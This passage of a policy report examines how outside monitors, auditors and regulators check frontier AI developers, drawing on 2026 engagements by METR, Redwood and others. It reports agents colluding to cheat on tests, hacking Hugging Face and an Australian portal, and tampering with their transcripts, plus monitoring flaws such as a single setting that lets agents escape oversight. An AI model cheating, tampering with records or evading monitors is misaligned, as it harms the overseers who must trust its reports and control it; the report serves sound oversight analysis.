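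There are some signs that the government might act. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, which Trump formed on 4 October. But according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the administration had released by a day later gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Trump had also ruled out federal regulation of AI. He called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That would be around the beginning of February if the count began when Trump announced the task force.

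Cato asks which agency would decide whether controls are robust, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen if a new developer didn't sign. It also worries that the lack of limits leaves the government free to punish companies arbitrarily, for instance through export controls, which it says the government has already used against Anthropic's models. A company that fears arbitrary punishment has good reason to show its auditor as little as possible. Clear penalties for specific failures would probably reduce auditors' access less than vague penalties that could follow from anything an auditor writes down.

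The signatories disagree about how far the accord should go. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

### A standards body of the companies' own

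Three of the six signatories are also planning an organisation that could become the common monitor the accord lacks. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Most of what is known about it comes from The Information's unnamed sources.

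The plan borrows from FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the proposed authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.

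These functions would fill several of the accord's gaps. Auditors would need qualifications not set by their clients alone, and general promises would have a shared definition, which might have prevented many of Wang and colleagues' disagreements. Common rules for reporting incidents would let members compare companies' records. But the authority will probably come too late for the accord's first deadline, 31 December, when the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

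The authority's designers have not agreed on whether it should inspect companies itself. Some want it to run its own safety tests because they think the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, has too few resources. If the authority only sets standards and approves auditors, it will not be a monitor, and each company's findings could stay as private as they are under the accord.

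Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out how the authority would enforce its standards. It could perhaps expel a member or withdraw an auditor's approval, but expulsion would do a company little harm unless customers, insurers or governments care about membership.

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, which could have reported its findings to the government. The White House drafted an order to create one, according to The Information's account as relayed by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved. A few days after the report appeared, both men signed the accord,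 which nobody outside their companies would supervise.

李 reports that the authority is not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round, though it could later if their models became capable enough. It might then monitor the three companies that volunteered to create it and miss others that need monitoring more. Some people in the industry worry instead that a body run by three leading developers could write standards that keep competitors out. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation.

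The working group had listed candidates for the authority's leadership, including METR founder Beth Barnes as a possible scientific adviser, but had not yet approached all of them. The authority had apparently not launched by early December.

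## What monitors found when AI companies let them inside

No shared monitor oversees the AI companies' joint commitments, but in 2026 some of the companies let outsiders examine their internal systems. METR, a non-profit, did most of this work. Although the visits were short and each company negotiated its own terms, these visits are the best evidence so far of what a monitor without enforcement power can find at a frontier developer and how the developer responds.

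### Four companies at once

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is the closest example so far of a single monitor without enforcement power overseeing several members of a joint commitment. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

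According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The reasoning is valuable because agents sometimes write down what they are planning. Charnock and colleagues cite other METR research in which monitors that could read the agents' reasoning caught 80% of bad behaviour on average, compared with 52% for monitors that could not.

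METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not yet make these highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but METR expected them to get better at this within months.

This judgement covered the industry as a whole and did not list faults for each company to repair, so we learn little from the pilot about whether companies correct the faults that monitors find. The pilot also did not check whether the companies had kept any promises. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies and let them anonymise information about themselves. That probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but it gave up much of the advantage of monitoring several members at once. In Andreoni and Petrie's experiment, showing players what others had given without identifying them made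 no difference.

A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its own information, so a list of participants can't show whether another company started and then withdrew.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A second round could be more useful than the first for judging whether companies correct problems, because METR could see whether they had changed their practices since.

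### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise separately from the four-company pilot. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

METR found several previously unknown flaws in Anthropic's monitoring. Some agent activity escaped monitoring, and simple attempts to mislead the monitoring models worked reliably. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have missed it.

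These discoveries show why a company's own figures need checking. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors, which may be accurate for the cases it tested but far too high for an agent that is trying to avoid detection. The discoveries do not give a detection rate themselves, because nobody knows how many flaws the evaluator missed.

One of these flaws was the monitoring gap that Anthropic closed in less than 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues say the company acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report does not describe what would have happened if it had refused. The evaluator apparently had no agreed way to take its findings to the board or anyone else. Anthropic's goodwill was enough in this case, but the company had invited the test.

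### Six days after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack practice targets, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know they were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood started work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July.

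METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring worked. Agents had also tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so the record did not always match what the agents had done.

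OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It also excluded its own investigation and repair plans. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded adequately.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days to clarify this. In their second report, they said the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On that last visit, they learned that a word they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name.

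OpenAI had no obligation to allow the four extra days. Two written complaints from a monitor with no power over the company were enough to get better access. It helped that OpenAI was still trying to understand the incident, and that a published report saying the company had supplied incomplete data would have been awkward.

Even with six days, the investigators missed a lot. They estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, and they could not query the model involved. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, as saying these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or lacking key details. More time and staff might have solved this problem, but enforcement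 power would not have.

OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning had not been running on these hacking tests. Charnock and colleagues note that after the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirements to training and testing in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

It is hard to credit the investigators with this change. OpenAI said the incident had forced it to slow its research at great cost, so it had a strong reason to act regardless of what the investigators wrote. They also could not check the repair, because repairs were outside their scope.

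### Repairs that nobody checked

METR and Redwood ran a separate test of OpenAI's agent monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The researchers found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored and another that could have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A monitor that recorded these flaws as corrected would be relying on the company's word, though the claim may well be true. With continuing access, the researchers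 could have checked the repairs by repeating the attacks that had worked, which should take much less time than finding them did.

At both companies, one or two outsiders found new flaws within three weeks. This is encouraging evidence that monitors can find flaws once they have access. The evidence that companies will act on what monitors find is weaker, partly because the published findings mostly concerned flaws that engineers could repair. None of them shows whether a company would follow a monitor's advice to delay a model.

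### Criticism of a risk report

It should be easier to see whether a monitor's criticism changes a published document, because anyone can compare the versions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that argued, among other things, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

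Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

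METR published two versions of its review. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. This suggests that Anthropic had accepted some of the criticism, but METR was not confirming that Anthropic had made the changes.

Even if Anthropic made every expected change, this would be an easy test of a monitor's influence. A company gives up little by correcting a miscounted answer or explaining its evidence better, and METR did not ask Anthropic to abandon its conclusion. If METR had judged the risk to be high, Anthropic would have had to choose between acting on the criticism and going ahead with its product.

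METR kept its access after the review. METR's *Updates* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, followed by reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In the earlier worked example about monitors' incentives, a harsh report had an even chance of ending the relationship. That looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, though METR's agreement with the conclusion may have made the criticism easier to accept.

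### Amodei's promise

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He proposed that companies host outside evaluators who could verify the slowdown. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised that Anthropic would give an outside team ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams.

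The evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally. Anthropic therefore does not have to wait for its rivals, but they have no agreement to hold it to.

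The redaction rule has critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company has already lost the argument on safety if it starts by reserving a right to redact. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects companies to decide what to remove based on political and commercial considerations.

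They have a point, because a serious security flaw is both unfavourable to the company and security-sensitive. The company could cut it from the report for a legitimate reason, and readers would lose the finding they most needed. But publishing the details before the company has fixed the flaw would help attackers. The evaluators could instead say that the company had removed something important, and publish more after the fix. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators state whether redactions affect their conclusions.

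Chiodo and Edwards also worry that evaluators who work beside a company's staff will become too friendly with them to criticise the company. This is a disadvantage of permanent access, which evaluators need to check repairs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings from time to time.

In October METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, according to METR's home page. That may be a step towards what Amodei promised, but a single assessment of one question is much less than a team with ongoing access.

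### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman of OpenAI followed Amodei in September by promising that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced a programme with four assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

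| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards success | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
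| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The limits in the table come from Mother Jones, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and AI blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

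Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI decides too much of what the assessors investigate for the investigation to be truly independent.

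OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides can be right, since access can be deep in one area and still be far from what an employee has. But Altman promised employee-level access, and the programme does not provide it.

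Some restrictions have a reasonable purpose. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify supervised devices and rules about copying, but they are a weaker reason to limit who an assessor may talk to inside the building.

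Even approved conversations with employees have limited use as evidence. Apollo may not publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo can therefore use interviews to decide what to investigate, but if it finds no other proof, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

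Another improvement is that METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.

OpenAI said that it supports the promises in the White House Accord, but thezvi points out that none of the programme's four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine models, training and tests. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, would come closer to the outside check of internal controls that the accord demands. In November, OpenAI and METR had agreed to it only in preliminary terms and had not settled its scope.

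### What the public may read

METR has worked with OpenAI under several sets of publication terms within a single year, and those terms have not steadily become more open. The pilot gave the companies no right to approve what METR published. A few months later, in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026).

| Engagement in 2026 | What the company could do to the public account |
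| --- | --- |
| Four-company pilot | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve the whole post |
| Hugging Face investigation | Redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
| Test of OpenAI's agent monitoring | Redact sensitive details from a broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
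| Apollo's assessment | Request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

For the monitoring test, readers got a summary of a 61-page report and could not tell what OpenAI had taken out. At the top of its report on the Hugging Face investigation, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. This is a simple way to warn readers about redactions without revealing what was removed, but it depends on the monitor's judgement of what is important. In the four-company pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

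If one agreement covered every member, a monitor would not have to negotiate these terms each time. Readers could also compare companies, because a gap in one report would mean the same as a gap in another.

### Money and access

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR does not depend on fees from the companies it examines. It took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the data with OpenAI's models. By August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The credits were worth less than 1% of that, so METR could probably afford to lose one company's credits.

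METR would find it much harder to replace access. It says its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the pilot. It offered them the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

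METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing. But a monitor that did not need the companies' goodwill might have investigated such a claim further. Few monitors disclose the pressure to keep that goodwill, and METR deserves credit for doing so. Its disclosure is good evidence that dependence on companies affects a monitor's decisions, but it does not show how much this changes what the public learns.

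In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators were concerned about more than METR's own future work. They knew that a damaging report might discourage other AI companies from inviting outsiders after an incident, and this affected how they handled drafting and redactions. A common monitor would face the same pressure from members it was not investigating.

According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a possible buyer has more influence over an assessor than an ordinary client does, so a common monitor would need rules about such offers.

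### The dismissals at OpenAI

A monitor also depends on employees willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the complaint was about the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety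 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

After the November announcement, Korbak described Altman's promise as an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this when Altman had already promised so much more.

The dispute concerns confidential exchanges, so outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, even if they do so while helping a monitor. But whatever the reason in this case, other employees have seen three colleagues who worked with outside investigators lose their jobs. Some will probably be more cautious with the new assessors, especially if they are unsure what they are allowed to discuss.

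It would help if the agreement with a monitor clearly stated what employees may tell the monitor and protected those who stay within those limits. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such agreements also preserve whistleblowing rights and protect people from retaliation for reporting serious safety risks.

### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government testers, also work by agreement with the companies, and neither can block a release.

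The American office, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Haven noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) that the full text was not public and that the announcement mentioned no consequence for a company that ignored the results. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI still described its agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

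Government testers have found serious problems on these terms. In 2025 CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way past those protections. Their combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI describes the collaboration as a way to find and fix such flaws, and says it has improved security.

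The British institute was still working with OpenAI in 2026. Charnock and colleagues cite a publication by the institute and OpenAI on the company's Astra model. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote. Monitors that rely on reading a model's reasoning may therefore learn less about what future agents intend to do.

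A government tester seems better placed than METR to escalate a finding, since it is already part of a government. But the company still decides whether to release a model unless that government has the power to stop it. ITPro reports that OpenAI held back a version of Astra in 2026 over safety worries, because the model had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI made that decision itself, and neither institute could have required it.

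## How the arrangement compares with other ways of checking

The outsiders who examined Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 could not have stopped either company from releasing a model. There are at least six other ways to check a company, and most make the findings easier to enforce. A company can hire an auditor voluntarily or because a law requires it. A government can station inspectors on site or set up a regulator that can impose penalties. An industry can create a body that fines or expels members, and computer chips can record how a company uses them.

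### Auditors that the company hires

An AI company can pay a firm to check whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reviewer could turn a broad promise into controls that it can mark yes or no. If the framework says the company will keep its safety argument for a model accurate after release, the controls might be that two named employees watch for changes and that staff review possible threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and reports any that are missing.

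The company decides how thorough the review is. In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer looks only at high-level material such as organisation charts, the company announces only that a review took place, and a bad result delays nothing. In the most thorough version, the reviewer tests technical systems, and the company holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. After either version, the company could truthfully say that outsiders had reviewed it. Neither version tests whether the framework itself is good.

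Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when they change. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the accounting firms of listed companies. AI auditors would then face something like the repeat measurements that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

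### Audits and disclosure required by law

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and went further than both by requiring audits.

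Unlike a voluntary monitor, the auditor has a legal right to the material it reasonably needs. The company may still restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on company premises. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot tie the fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and must justify each redaction. The state attorney general is entitled only to the redacted copy, so the government may never see everything the auditor wrote.

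According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require an audit. The state can fine developers for false statements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for later laws.

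In November 2026 California still had to decide basic questions about how to apply SB 53, including which companies to cover, how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues think the state will need more capacity for outside evaluation. For now, the law falls between voluntary self-reporting and the Illinois audit, because companies can be punished for lying but do not have to let an outsider check their reports.

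### Inspectors on site every day

Resident inspectors see a company on ordinary days, and they are still there to check when it says it has fixed something. Charnock and colleagues give two American examples besides the meat inspectors without whom a slaughterhouse cannot operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

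Meat inspectors have the most immediate power, because they can stop a production line on the spot. Inspectors at banks and nuclear plants mostly report to their agencies, which can then issue orders.

Stationing inspectors on site or giving them enforcement power does not guarantee that problems get fixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at nuclear plants in the 1980s, but it learned from engineers hired by the plant's owner that operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping on the job. Bank supervisors can know about problems for years without forcing a bank to solve them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

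Charnock and colleagues point to rules in nuclear power and banking that keep inspectors from growing too close to a company by making them rotate, or wait before taking a job there. Similar rules would be harder to apply in AI because it has few qualified evaluators.

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators desks and ongoing access, which would let them see some of what a resident inspector sees. But unlike a bank, which cannot remove its examiners, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

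### An industry body that can expel

American brokerage firms fund and belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for them and inspects them. Members must provide records and testimony when FINRA asks. It can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

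In June 2021 FINRA ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers. Part of the case concerned outages in March 2020 that locked customers out of their accounts. FINRA had strong enforcement powers, but it imposed the penalty 15 months after the outages.

No law requires an AI developer to join the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so expulsion from it would not have the same force.

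### Regulators with penalties

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission regulate the most capable models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and test a model, and the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers, a year after companies' duties began. Charnock and colleagues note that the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, also calls for independent outside evaluators.

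Australia began planning a regulator after a voluntary system worked poorly. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September by messaging a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would impose "significant penalties" on those that did not. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not defined a frontier AI company or published a draft law, a start date or the size of the penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*,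 the country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models and the regulator would handle enforcement.

How much the regulator learns could depend on whether the law widens "limited use" protections, which restrict the government's use of volunteered information in enforcement action against the company that provided it. A parliamentary committee recommended wider protections. The November announcement did not include them, although the government has separately agreed to explore something similar. Such protections could reduce the loss of access that made penalties counterproductive in the earlier worked example. They could also let a company protect itself by reporting a problem just before an inspector found it, so the law would need to limit them to early reports.

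### Chips that keep a record

The simplest hardware check shows where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 km away. Location checks are already entering commercial use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

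More ambitious designs would check how a company uses its chips. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. An inspector later examines a random sample of chips, and the company has to show the training runs that produced the fingerprints. The inspector repeats small parts of those runs to check the company's account. A secret run would leave fingerprints that the company could not explain.

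Monitors could use records from AI chips to check a promise to limit the size or pace of training, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. These records would do little to check a promise to have a person review every alarm, because chips don't record whether anyone read an alarm and understood it. A company could also train on chips outside the scheme, so somebody would have to track who owns those chips.

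### The seven arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Access | Who chooses and pays | Right to publish | Power to compel | Speed | How a member can escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-binding monitor | What members agree to show | Members choose; members or donors pay | Whatever the agreement allows | None | Can warn a member within hours | Narrow the access or leave |
| Hired auditor | What the contract covers | The company does both | Usually the company decides | None | Weeks or months | Pick a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
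| Illinois audit | All material reasonably needed | The company does both | The company publishes a redacted report | None for the auditor; the state can seek fines | Once a year | Write a modest framework; redact |
| Resident inspectors | Daily, by law | Government chooses; fees or taxes pay | Nuclear reports are mostly public; bank findings are confidential | Orders from the agency; meat inspectors can stop work | Hours or days | Conceal problems or give up the business |
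| FINRA | Records and testimony on demand | FINRA chooses; members pay | Publishes disciplinary results | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Often a year or more | Appeal or leave the trade |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models on demand | Government does both | Limited by confidentiality rules | Fines, restriction, withdrawal | Probably months | Go to court or stay out of the EU |
| Hardware verification | What the chips record | The parties would have to agree | The parties would have to agree | None, unless the chips can lock | Nearly immediate | Use other chips or tamper |

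A checker with more power does not necessarily act faster. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, can put a firm out of business but often takes a long time to punish anyone, while a monitor without enforcement power can warn a company the same day it finds a problem.

### A broken safeguard a week before release

Suppose an evaluator finds, seven days before a developer plans to release a model, that the company's AI agents can escape monitoring by changing one setting. METR found a real flaw like this at Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting removed the label.

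In the invented case, the repair takes three weeks, so fixing the system first delays the release by 14 days. The delay costs the company $3 million a day, or $42 million in total. The company's annual revenue is $20 billion.

A non-binding monitor that finds a flaw before a release tells the company that afternoon, but the company may decide to release on time and repair the system afterwards. Anthropic closed a different gap within a day of hearing about it, but that fix didn't require postponing a product. A monitor that can publish immediately can warn the public and the other members, though a company allowed to redact security-sensitive material can keep the flaw out of the report.

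A hired auditor would give its findings to the company, and its contract would probably not say what the company must do about them. The exception is a company that has already agreed to hold back releases when it fails a review, as in the stricter versions that Homewood and colleagues describe. The company could still break that promise, but it is more useful than a decision made in the final week before a release, because the company made it before knowing how much a delay would hurt.

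The Illinois audit would be no faster. Even if the auditor delivered its report on the day it found the flaw, the company could wait 30 days to publish it, by which time the model would have been on sale for 23 days. An auditor who visits once a year might also be absent that week.

Resident inspectors would do best, because they would have a good chance of finding the flaw earlier and their agency could order the company to wait. If AI inspectors had the powers of meat inspectors, the release could not go ahead without them.

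An AI version of FINRA could demand the records at once, but a full disciplinary case would take far longer than a week. It could seek a temporary order, as FINRA can in urgent cases after a hearing. Whether the order arrived in time would depend on how quickly the evaluator told the authority and how strongly the company fought the order.

The EU AI Office could restrict the model if it knew about the flaw, but an evaluator under contract to the company might have no duty to tell the Office. The Australian proposal has the same gap, because nobody has yet decided whether a safeguard that fails in a test, without causing harm, counts as an incident.

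Hardware checks would probably miss the problem because the flaw is in the approved monitoring software. The company was running that software, and chips could confirm that it was.

The size of the penalty matters as well as its speed. Suppose the flaw breaks a binding promise and the company thinks only about money. It would not spend $42 million on a delay to avoid a $1 million fine in Illinois, even if the fine were certain. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, so a 7% chance of paying it would be enough to justify the delay. But that is the largest possible fine, and a company that expected a smaller one would delay only if the chance of being fined were higher.

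### The case for leaving power out

The best reason to appoint a monitor without enforcement power is that people may tell it more. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior managers. They also expect staff to be more open when a company keeps its reviews confidential. They warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when reviewers can read their messages. An engineer who thinks a candid answer could lead to a fine for the company has more reason to hold back. In the invented case, the evaluator might never have found the flaw if an engineer had not explained how the labels worked.

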